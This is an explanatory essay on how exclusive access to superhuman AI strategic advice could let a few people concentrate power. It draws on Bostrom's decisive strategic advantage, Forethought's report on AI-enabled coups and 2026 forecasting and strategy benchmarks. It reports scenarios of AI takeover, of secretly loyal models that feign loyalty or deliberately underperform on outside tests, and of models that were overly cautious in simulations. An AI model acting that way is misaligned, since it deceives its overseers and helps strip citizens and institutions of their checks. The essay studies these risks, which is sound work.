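# Exclusive access to superhuman strategic advice and the concentration of power

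## What is the worry about exclusive strategic advice?

Strategic advice is guidance on which goals to pursue, which moves to make and how others will respond. It applies where success depends on what other people do, as in elections, lawsuits, takeover bids and wars. Until recently, leaders got this advice from people, who can quit, talk to a journalist or go to work for the other side. Some researchers expect AI systems to become better strategic advisers than any person or team. They argue that if only a few people can consult those systems, those few may outmaneuver their rivals, as well as the courts, legislatures, boards and voters that ought to restrain them.

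The leader of a governing party might have sole access to a system that predicts voters, courts and rivals better than any human team. Suppose the leader wants friendlier judges on the constitutional court and could add seats, lower the retirement age, or change the appointment procedure and wait. Whether each option works depends on how others react. The coalition partner may walk out, the sitting judges may strike the law down, or the opposition may use the dispute to win votes. Human advisers would argue for weeks and still end up guessing. The system estimates each reaction and picks the order of moves likely to meet the least resistance. If the coalition partner objects, it produces a new plan within hours. None of this need be illegal, and the opposition has only human pollsters and lawyers to help it respond.

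Exclusive access means that one person or a small group can use an AI capability that rivals and overseers cannot match. A leader's system would be much less useful if the opposition could consult an equally good one. The important measure is therefore the adviser gap, the difference in quality between the best advice one actor can get and the best its rivals can get at the same time.

The worry is that exclusive advice could concentrate power, shifting control over decisions to so few people that others can no longer check or remove them. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in treating power as the ability to get the outcomes one favors even when others resist. They split the extreme case into three steps: AI helps an actor acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched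 that nobody can contest or reverse it. A party leader who wins one fight over a court has taken at most the first step and could still lose the next election.

### Advice compared with weapons, hacking and labor

A powerful AI could give its owner more than advice. It could design weapons, break into other people's computers, or supply a workforce that obeys orders a human employee would refuse. These capabilities would let the owner get results without other people's agreement. But people still have to act on advice. Someone has to file the suit, give the speech or vote for the bill, and any of them may refuse.

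On the other hand, getting advice from an AI doesn't require building a factory or installing the AI in the army's computers. Taking the advice is legal almost everywhere, and overseers would have little to notice. The owner can also ask the adviser how to get the weapons, the hacking tools or the workforce.

### From Bostrom to the Forethought report

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea an early and influential form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom named six skills a machine would need to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing covered planning, forecasting and setting priorities to reach a distant goal, including against intelligent opposition. Bostrom called each of these skills a "superpower" if it was strong enough. According to *Superintelligence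 8*, a summary written for an online reading group, the skill had to substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization.

Bostrom's other concept is the decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A modest head start could produce one if progress speeds up near the end. Bostrom imagined a project that takes a year to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it, with nine months of slower progress followed by three of explosive improvement. A competitor six months behind would still be three months away from the explosive phase when the leader finished.

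In Bostrom's main scenario, the machine takes over. A human group with a comparable lead might hold back from seizing power, partly because revolutions often turn out differently from what their leaders promised, and that uncertainty deters people from irreversible steps. A good enough adviser would weaken this restraint by telling a hesitant leader how the aftermath would probably go. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, came closer to the worry about exclusive advice in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion post about Bostrom's book. Kokotajlo wrote that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as "strategic advisor" to one of them, though the AI still ends up in charge in that scenario.

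Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about a human using AI to seize power, rather than an AI seizing it. It starts from the fact that dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and this dependence spreads power through society. AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields could end that dependence. A head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company might then seize a state with very few human supporters, even in an established democracy. The AI could be much less capable than in Bostrom's scenario, since it has to beat the best experts and not the rest of civilization put together. The report stresses that the systems of April 2025 were still far below this level.

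The report names three risk factors. First, the leaders of an institution could replace its human staff with AI systems openly loyal to them alone. Second, someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve someone other than their apparent user. Third, a few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities that help with seizing power. Strategic planning is one of these capabilities, along with weapons development, cyber offense and persuasion.

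Openly or secretly loyal AI systems are most dangerous once governments and armies use them. Exclusive access to a good AI adviser could matter well before then, and it also increases the other risks. Forethought describes a head of state who asks an AI adviser how to get loyal systems into the military, and then whether the installed systems are loyal enough to support a coup. The adviser could also help with backsliding, the gradual removal of checks on a leader from inside the political system.

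Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar base their case for superhuman ability largely on the number and speed of AI systems. If these systems came to use computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030, and each might do a month's or a year's thinking in a day. That is a strong argument about research and engineering, but extra thinking may help less in politics, where so much depends on what other people have not yet decided. The three authors acknowledge that it is unclear how large AI's edge over humans would be in campaigning, dealmaking and strategy, but they consider the danger likely enough to recommend sharing these capabilities widely.

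### The argument in four links

Without the coups and the robots, the worry about advice comes down to four claims:

1. AI systems judge strategic questions better than the best human teams.
2. Only a few people can use the best of these systems.
3. Better advice turns into control over decisions.
4. Rivals and overseers do not catch up or intervene before that control has hardened.

The full worry needs all of them at once, though each can be partly true.

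If AI judgment never surpasses that of the best human advisers, the party leader would get memos faster and save on salaries. But large parties and governments can already hire very good people, so the gap in the quality of advice would stay small. Other routes to a coup would remain open. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson pointed out that a president who gets the army's robots to obey the president alone doesn't need a genius strategist, because the plan is obvious. The argument about advice would therefore fail, but much of the Forethought report would still hold.

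If instead the systems are excellent and everyone has them, the leader's opponents can ask them what the leader is likely to try next and how to block it. Forethought grants that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country under those conditions, because different actors could keep each other in check. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives some reasons why access might stay broad. Progress from using AI to improve AI may stall, letting laggards catch up, and commercial competition may keep giving consumers smarter models. But even if everyone can use the same models, people with more inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, can get longer or better reasoning from them. Forethought warns that access to the best strategic capabilities may stay exclusive if a few people hold most of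 that compute.

The step from good advice to actual power has drawn the most doubt. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Davis noted that brains grew a great deal over the course of evolution before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom's superintelligence might be to us what a man is to a mouse, or it might be only what an elephant is to a mouse. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a firm that used AI to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing everyone else's. 80,000 Hours concedes that having very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of key institutions, since the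 people who run them now will fight to keep their power.

One participant in the same discussion cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards, as a case of decisive strategic advantage. Others replied that disease was responsible for much of the Spaniards' success and that many local rebels had joined them. Kokotajlo thought the rebels made the comparison better, because an AI could find allies in the same way. The conquests do show outsiders exploiting other people's quarrels. But the Spaniards also had better weapons, so we can't tell from this example how much of their success came from strategy.

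Davidson was also cautious when asked on AXRP whether exclusive access would be enough for a head of state to stage a coup without loyal AI forces, calling it "a lot less clear". He thinks the most obvious use of the adviser would be to work out how to get loyal systems deployed. Doubts about whether advice is enough apply most to an outsider who has a superb adviser and nothing else. A head of state already commands a party, a budget and a police force, and needs the advice only to use them better. If advice added little to even an incumbent's power, exclusive access would still be unfair, in the way that having the best lawyer in town is unfair, but it would not threaten the constitution.

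Finally, the advantage may be real but too short to matter. A leader who has the best adviser for six months might win an election in that time and then face opponents with systems just as good. The lasting effect depends on whether the leader can use those months to make a change that nobody can later undo, which might include packing a court but not striking a clever budget deal. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast gains in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they were unexpected, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if the gains came slowly. 80,000 Hours suggests that rapid AI progress could also leave election cycles too slow to have much influence. Courts and legislatures cannot respond to an adviser they don't know about.

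### Why a faithful adviser does not remove the danger

Much research on AI risk concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Solving alignment would not remove the worry about exclusive strategic advice. If a user wants to get rid of a hostile court, an adviser that serves the user faithfully will look for the best way to do it.

Forethought argues that the risk of AI-enabled coups exists whether or not alignment succeeds. If people learn to align AI with a chosen goal, someone can align it with the wishes of one person. If they fail without noticing, a leader may attempt a coup using systems that only pretend to be loyal, and the coup may succeed until the systems take power for themselves. Only obvious misalignment offers some protection, because few people would attempt a coup with a system they know they cannot trust. Daniel Filan, the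 host of AXRP, remarked that the technology behind a loyal robot army simply is alignment. Davidson partly agreed, saying that if everyone knew alignment was unsolved, solving it would make such coups more likely.

Developers can train a system to refuse some of its user's requests, and Forethought recommends rules for such refusals. These rules are hard to write for strategic advice, because honest campaigns also want to know how a judge will rule or which legislators might defect. Forethought notes that some misuse is hard to separate from legal activity such as lobbying, and that a pattern of misuse may become visible only over many sessions. For example, the party leader could ask a hundred questions about the court, each of which a law professor might also ask.

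## How good is AI at strategic judgment today?

A party leader who wants friendlier judges needs an adviser that can forecast events, such as whether the coalition partner will leave. The adviser must also choose among the available moves, anticipate how opponents will respond, and keep the plan on course for months as circumstances change. Researchers have studied forecasting far more than the other skills because they can score a forecast once the outcome is known.

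During 2026 the best AI forecasting systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. AI agents that run simulated companies still make expensive mistakes, and the same agent may do very well on one attempt and go bankrupt on the next. No good test yet measures how well AI reads an opponent or would handle months of political maneuvering.

### Predicting which products will attract money

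A fair test of forecasting has to use events that haven't happened yet, because a language model may remember an outcome that its training text covers. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, therefore used live campaigns on Kickstarter, a website where inventors ask the public to fund new products. They chose 30 American technology projects that had launched after the models' training data ended, and collected all the predictions between October 31 and November 2, 2025, while the campaigns were still raising money. Models and people read the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the product's name and the amount raised so far.

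Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order in case it favored whichever project came first, and predicted which would raise more money. Its ranking ordered the projects by how many of these 870 comparisons they won. A group of 346 people with management experience judged three pairs each, and Csaszar and colleagues pooled their answers into a single ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, without computer help, while being filmed.

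The measure of success was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one exactly and about 0 if the prediction is no better than chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, and most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored almost as high. The investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' pooled ranking scored 0.19. Gemini put 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor, 56% for the managers, and 50% for guessing at random. Combining human judgments with the best model's did not improve on the model alone.

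Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. Success did not follow general ability very closely. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI systems, although they did well on most common benchmarks, and one small version of Google's Gemma model beat a much larger one. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since there were only 30 projects. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since.

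Unlike a rival politician, Kickstarter backers don't know about the forecast and have no reason to defeat it. The strategy scholars Felin and Zenger raise an older objection, that innovative strategies come from new theories about how the world works and not from patterns in existing data. The tournament doesn't settle that dispute, since the models only ranked other people's ideas. Still, choosing among other people's proposals is a large part of what leaders do, and the best models did it better than any of the humans in the tournament.

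### Have AI systems caught up with the best forecasters?

Questions about elections, wars and interest rates are closer to what a political adviser would face. The usual human standard on such questions is set by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters on two types of question. "Dataset questions" concern regularly updated series such as stock prices. "Market questions" come from prediction platforms, where many people bet on or estimate the chance of an event, and often concern one-off events.

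The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that the performance of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, made by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gathers forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

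"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi the test gave p = 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy or with a modest gap in either direction. The human forecasts were also two years old, since the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute used statistical extrapolation to compare them with AI systems that answered later questions. It acknowledged that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and promised a new round of human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

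Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* was a sharper reply, published a week later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters in 2024 had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their estimates as news comes in. Good Judgment also suspected the AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

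Good Judgment also cited a test by the *Financial Times* on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The newspaper's AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s and the AI's estimate fluctuated below 90% before rising. The Fed did cut rates, but a single meeting is little evidence of who has better judgment.

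To see how much of AI models' ForecastBench scores copying could explain, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by always repeating the market price. In August 2026 it was 70.9 on the benchmark's index. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without seeing the price, close to the 50 they would have earned by answering "50%" to every question. When they saw the price they scored 68.1, still less than if they had copied it. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

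Cassi, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, came closest. Both probably add some information beyond the market price, and about the same amount. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so the objection about copying weakens their comparison with Cassi less than it weakens the comparison with ordinary models.

But the party leader's secret plan has no market price. A system that relies on other people's estimates could be excellent at forecasting next month's interest rate and poor at forecasting how the coalition partner would react to a proposal that nobody outside the leader's office has heard of. Scores that forecasters earn without seeing anyone else's answers are therefore more informative about strategic advice.

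### A cleaner contest

The forecasting website Metaculus comes closer to that. It gives AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters the same questions over the same months, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then combines the ten best bots into one team and the ten professionals into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

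| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots showed no sign of catching up with the professionals in the first year, but then the gap almost closed. In the spring of 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the totals were nearly level. In the newest results, published on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals' lead over the summer was far too small to show that they were better than the bots (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

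A leader who buys one forecasting system won't get the performance of a team of ten such systems. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team. The bots trailed the professionals on yes-or-no questions and led on numeric ones, although Metaculus warns that the samples were small. If that pattern holds, it is mildly reassuring about politics, where so much depends on whether somebody will do something.

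The best systems also add more to a language model than a search engine. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports that a fairly simple bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a news service entered the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for humans and bots, and came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered most often. A specialized system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot was in the lead and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

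An AI forecaster that is only as accurate as a human one is still far cheaper and faster. The blogger Scott Alexander paid $8 to ask one how likely colds were to become half as common by 2040, as he describes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). Five minutes later it gave a forecast of 7%, with 212 sources. A second AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks to answer such a question and charge tens of thousands of dollars. With AI, the party leader could therefore get a forecast for every version of the court plan and update them all each morning.

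Speed may also explain some of the more startling success stories. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. An AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes, while a person may need hours for each one. If speed is the explanation, profits like these come at least partly from checking more markets, and they don't prove that the AI judges any single question better than a good human.

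It's unclear how much further forecasting can improve. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans work in teams. They argue that much of what happens in politics is random and that good forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict. If they are right, a rival's exclusive system would have little advantage over ten good forecasters, except that it would produce answers sooner. The near tie of 2026 is consistent with their prediction and with the opposite view, but Alexander thinks the trend will show within a year or two whether they are right.

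### Running a company

Forecasters answer questions that someone else has written, but a strategist also has to decide which questions matter, commit money or people, and deal with the consequences. Researchers mostly test AI models' strategic judgment with simulated companies, because they can put many models in exactly the same situation.

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested AI models on a game from business school courses. The player runs a battery company for eight years and divides a research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. Allen and McDonald disguised the company and product names so that models could not rely on published solutions. The score combined total profit, total revenue and the final year's revenue from the new technology.

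One study compared 34 models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. Lighter models from late 2024 and early 2025 did best, with OpenAI's o3-mini at the top, and several of them beat the students' average. The more advanced models of mid-to-late 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average. They tended to earn good profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one. In one run, GPT-5 paused all research on the new technology, and its output gave long lead times and a poor fit with the current market as the reasons.

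The newer models were not necessarily worse strategists. The instructions did not say what to aim for, and a model that took profit to be the goal largely achieved it. When Allen and McDonald told the models to emphasize the new technology, GPT-5 and its peers did slightly better but still trailed the best scores from the open-ended version. The same instruction badly hurt o3-mini, which overspent on the new technology and lost its job early. The students had been studying this trade-off in class, which gave them a hint that the models didn't get.

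*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a harder and more recent test, puts AI agents in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. An agent can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large clients and post on social media. It must use sales records and complaints to infer how satisfied its customers are and how much they would pay. Meanwhile, competitors improve, customers' tastes change, and the economy rises and falls.

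Sixteen models played three times each, and only three finished any run with more money than they started with: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million in its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. A simple set of fixed rules, without a language model, ended with $15.8 million. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a perfect player could reach about $2.2 billion.

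The comparison with the rules is a little unfair to the models, because Chen and colleagues tried various settings for the rules in the simulator and kept the best, while an agent had to learn about the market as it ran the company. The results also include no human managers, so we can't tell how far the models are from expert level, and most people might go bankrupt too.

The models' unreliability is harder to explain away. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, and Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of three. An investor who backs many startups could tolerate this failure rate more easily than a leader moving against a constitutional court, who probably gets only one try.

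Chen and colleagues also looked at what the better agents did differently. In the first weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted their own cash balance a month ahead much more accurately than the weaker models they were compared with, so forecasting skill seems to help with planning. Claude Fable 5 also put 88% of its product development money into improvements for particular groups of customers, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, and it kept revising its plan until late in the run.

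Some of the failures may have come from the software around the models, which cleared each agent's working memory at the start of every simulated week, except for its standing instructions and a file of its own notes. When Chen and colleagues switched Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to their makers' own coding tools, both took fewer steps per day and did worse. A firm or party that designed the software carefully might get considerably more out of the same model. But the length of the simulation was not the only difficulty. In a 50-day version, none of the models tested finished above its starting balance, though that is also very little time for a new company to earn its money back.

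### Weighing advice and daring to act

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different benchmark, also called CEO-Bench, in which the model plays a chief executive who has to move money between divisions. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing all want different things, and each knows something the others don't. The model must produce a plan that stays within the company's limits. Its score, which is calculated by fixed rules, depends on how well it weighs the advice, how well the plan's boldness suits the situation and whether it takes earlier decisions into account.

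The five models, which included Gemma-4-27B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small or old by the standards of mid-2026, and each played the 13 scenarios only once. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the best systems would do. The models nearly always produced a workable plan but were bad at judging how bold to be. They tended to choose cautious options when the situation was unclear, to adopt one executive's view wholesale, or to overlook what had happened in earlier rounds. The models that engaged most with the conflicting advice also tended to act less decisively.

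The models were too cautious in all three studies. GPT-5 protected the battery company's old business. Claude Opus 4.7, in the 500-day startup, responded to difficulty by spending less and waiting. The models that Dai and colleagues tested hesitated when the signals conflicted. An adviser this cautious would probably tell the party leader to leave the court alone for now. But the caution may come more from how companies train their models than from limits on what the models can do, and Claude Fable 5 showed less of it than its predecessors, so it would be unwise to rely on it as a safeguard.

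### Reading opponents

The simulated companies face rivals, but these rivals have no intentions for the player to infer. In the startup game of Chen and colleagues, the competitor partly follows a timetable and partly reacts to the player. When it reacts, customers' expectations rise by *u* × *I*, where *I* is the player's total improvement in quality so far and *u* is a random number between 0.2 and 0.5. If the player has improved the product by 10 points, customers come to expect 2 to 5 points more. This competitor can't bluff, hold a grudge or accept a deal. Even so, the game became significantly easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Chen and colleagues removed it.

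Researchers can make the opponent more lifelike by having another language model play it, but that model may be too gullible. Chen and colleagues point to an earlier simulation, Vending-Bench, in which an AI supplier could reward the player for promises that no real business would believe. An experienced coalition partner would want a written commitment. Contests between AI models can show which is stronger, but not how either would fare against someone with thirty years in politics.

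AI has beaten the best humans at chess, Go and StarCraft II. As Allen and McDonald note, those systems learned from millions of past plays. A constitutional crisis can't be replayed that way, and the people involved can change the rules partway through. Language models can attempt unfamiliar situations without such practice, but their record in negotiation and other strategic games is mixed so far. In a survey of earlier work, Dai and colleagues report that models cooperate too much, treat risk inconsistently and have a weak grasp of what opponents are thinking. Some of that work dates from 2023, so current models may well do better.

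### Political maneuver over months

The closest thing to a test of political judgment is a set of forecasts about American democracy. Bright Line Watch regularly surveys political scientists on how well US democracy is working. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) presents the views of 568 political scientists alongside forecasts from people on Metaculus and from the AI systems of two companies, Mantic and FutureSearch.

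In July 2026 the political scientists rated American democracy at 60 out of 100. The human forecasters predicted that the rating would fall to 51 by the end of the year, while both AI systems predicted 56. The AI systems also gave a higher probability than the humans did that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede. Bright Line Watch draws on an index of 37 events that would count as democratic erosion, 11 of which had already happened in 2025 and 2026. There should eventually be enough outcomes to tell whether people or AI systems forecast this kind of politics better. However, a forecaster could predict all of these events correctly without knowing how to cause or prevent any of them.

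Another difficulty is that the spring questions on Metaculus were all due to resolve between January and May 2026, while a plan to capture a court could take years. Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that there is much less evidence on how AI forecasters handle long-term, society-wide or very unusual events. Alexander asked two of them for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which Alexander's own movement supports. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at, and admitted that this conclusion was convenient. It may also be correct, but there is no track record to test it against.

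Most of the party leader's questions are also conditional, such as how the sitting judges will respond if the government lowers the retirement age, or if it adds seats instead. Once the leader picks one option, nobody can find out what the other would have led to, so part of the advice can't be scored. Fights over constitutional courts are too rare and too different from one another for researchers to compare leaders who took the advice with leaders who didn't, as doctors do with a new drug.

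## How could the best advice end up in only a few hands?

Scott Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast, and the party leader's opponents could buy the same service. As long as developers sell their best models to anyone, the gap between the advice available to a government and to its opposition should stay small. It could widen if one developer pulled far ahead of the others, if the people running a developer kept its best models for themselves, or if a government decided who may use them. It could also widen if one side had much more computing power to run the same model.

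In 2026, American companies and the US government several times kept a leading model from the public, for anywhere from days to about two months, mainly because of cybersecurity. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best public models by roughly three to seven months. These head starts are modest at the current pace of progress, but they could grow.

### One developer pulls ahead

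Training a leading model is very expensive, while serving one more customer costs little. Forethought notes that natural monopolies have the same cost structure, which favors the company that can spread its costs over the most customers. As costs rise, fewer organizations can afford to develop leading models. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and adds that data centers could cost hundreds of billions.

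A developer could also pull ahead by using AI to speed up AI research. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another when it builds a system that can do its researchers' work, and the system triples the pace of its research. By the time the second developer builds a similar system three months later, the first has made progress that would previously have taken nine months. If its newer systems speed up research further, its lead keeps growing.

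A government might merge private AI projects into one, either to keep the technology away from terrorists and rival states or to pool scarce chips. By April 2025, a US congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Forethought thinks centralization could create a lead of many years. Whoever held such a lead could protect it by buying more chips, lobbying for rules that hold back competitors, or sabotaging their projects.

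So far no company has pulled far ahead of the others. When Forethought published its report, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. Eighteen months later the same companies were still in front. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October on the research group Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that rising costs will force companies out, since they have had some time to do so. It is weaker evidence about AI-driven research, because Forethought expects that to produce a sudden lead only once AI can do the research itself.

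### The best version stays inside

Developers use a new model themselves before they sell it, a practice called internal deployment. Forethought reported in 2025 that companies were using their models months before releasing them to the public. Employees also had "helpful-only" versions with few safeguards, which answer requests that the public version would refuse. An executive who wanted advice on outmaneuvering a regulator could therefore use a newer model, with fewer safeguards, than the regulator's staff could.

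Many employees share this privilege today, but Forethought expects developers to give fewer people access as models become more dangerous. It thinks companies would withhold superhuman strategic planning from the public for a long time, and perhaps from some of their own staff. A chief executive might get around these restrictions by demanding unmonitored access, citing productivity or lower legal risk. A head of state or a general could cite national security. Senior executives also influence how a company divides its computing power, so they could direct more of it to their own questions.

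Researchers have access to the models now largely because they need them for their work. If AI could do that work, a company could replace the researchers and leave a few top managers in direct control of the systems. Ordinary business reasons could be enough for this to happen, since human researchers are expensive and a company that kept them might fall behind. But each departure would leave one fewer person who might notice what the managers are asking their AI adviser and tell the board or a journalist. For a while, a company may instead want to hire more researchers if AI makes each of them more productive.

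Forethought also warns that leaders might hide how good their models are. Rivals who don't know about a capability have no reason to hurry to match it. In April 2025 no rule required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. A small group whose AI did the research could build successive models without involving anyone else, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on outside tests.

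### More thinking from the same model

Even when everyone is allowed to use a model, those with more money can use it more. Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one. At that price, $10,000 buys 200 million tokens and $1 million buys 20 billion. A party with the larger budget could have the model draft a hundred times as many plans for the court, work out how the judges and the coalition partner might respond to each, and keep the best.

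Some of that extra work would help, as combining ten bots did on Metaculus. But those bots were different systems, and running one model ten times probably helps less because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on benchmarks had depended on using more expensive models, so the best answers may stay expensive even as good ones become cheap.

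A large opposition party can afford all the computing that would help it answer an ordinary political question. Inequality matters more if good advice takes a whole data center, since very few people control one. Data centers also differ enormously in capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the computing capacity of Huawei's center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The owner of a center like Colossus 2 could, in principle, interrupt its normal business for a weekend and use all of it on a single problem.

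### The restrictions of 2026

The party leader doesn't run an AI company, so to get a private adviser, the leader would need either a favor from someone who does or the power to decide who may use a new model. In 2026 the US government began to use this kind of power, after a company had voluntarily restricted a model.

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities in the document describing the model's abilities and tests. The company was especially worried about hacking, because AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that nearly 50 organizations got the model through Project Glasswing, a program meant to strengthen existing software against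 such attacks. Anthropic invited about 150 more in June. The roughly 200 members came from over 15 countries and reportedly included Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026).

Mythos Preview was good at more than hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that it broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. For about two months, Glasswing's members had a better model than Anthropic's other customers, who got one of this class in early June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic gave Glasswing's members the model to defend software, but a model like that could also help a company plan a takeover bid.

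*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after an assessment of their hacking abilities, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Because the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, the government could have access more than 30 days before the general public.

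Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Claude Mythos 5, a restricted version of the same model. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable from the public altogether until July 1, although the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described them as a ban on foreign users. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traced the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. The article called the decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of Anthropic.

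OpenAI was next to restrict access, limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request. It also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, as Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, reported. Twelve days later the administration approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner. Conner's think tank leans left and opposes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had also concluded in June that the voluntary program was really a licensing regime. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and refused to publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models the framework covers among the unknowns.

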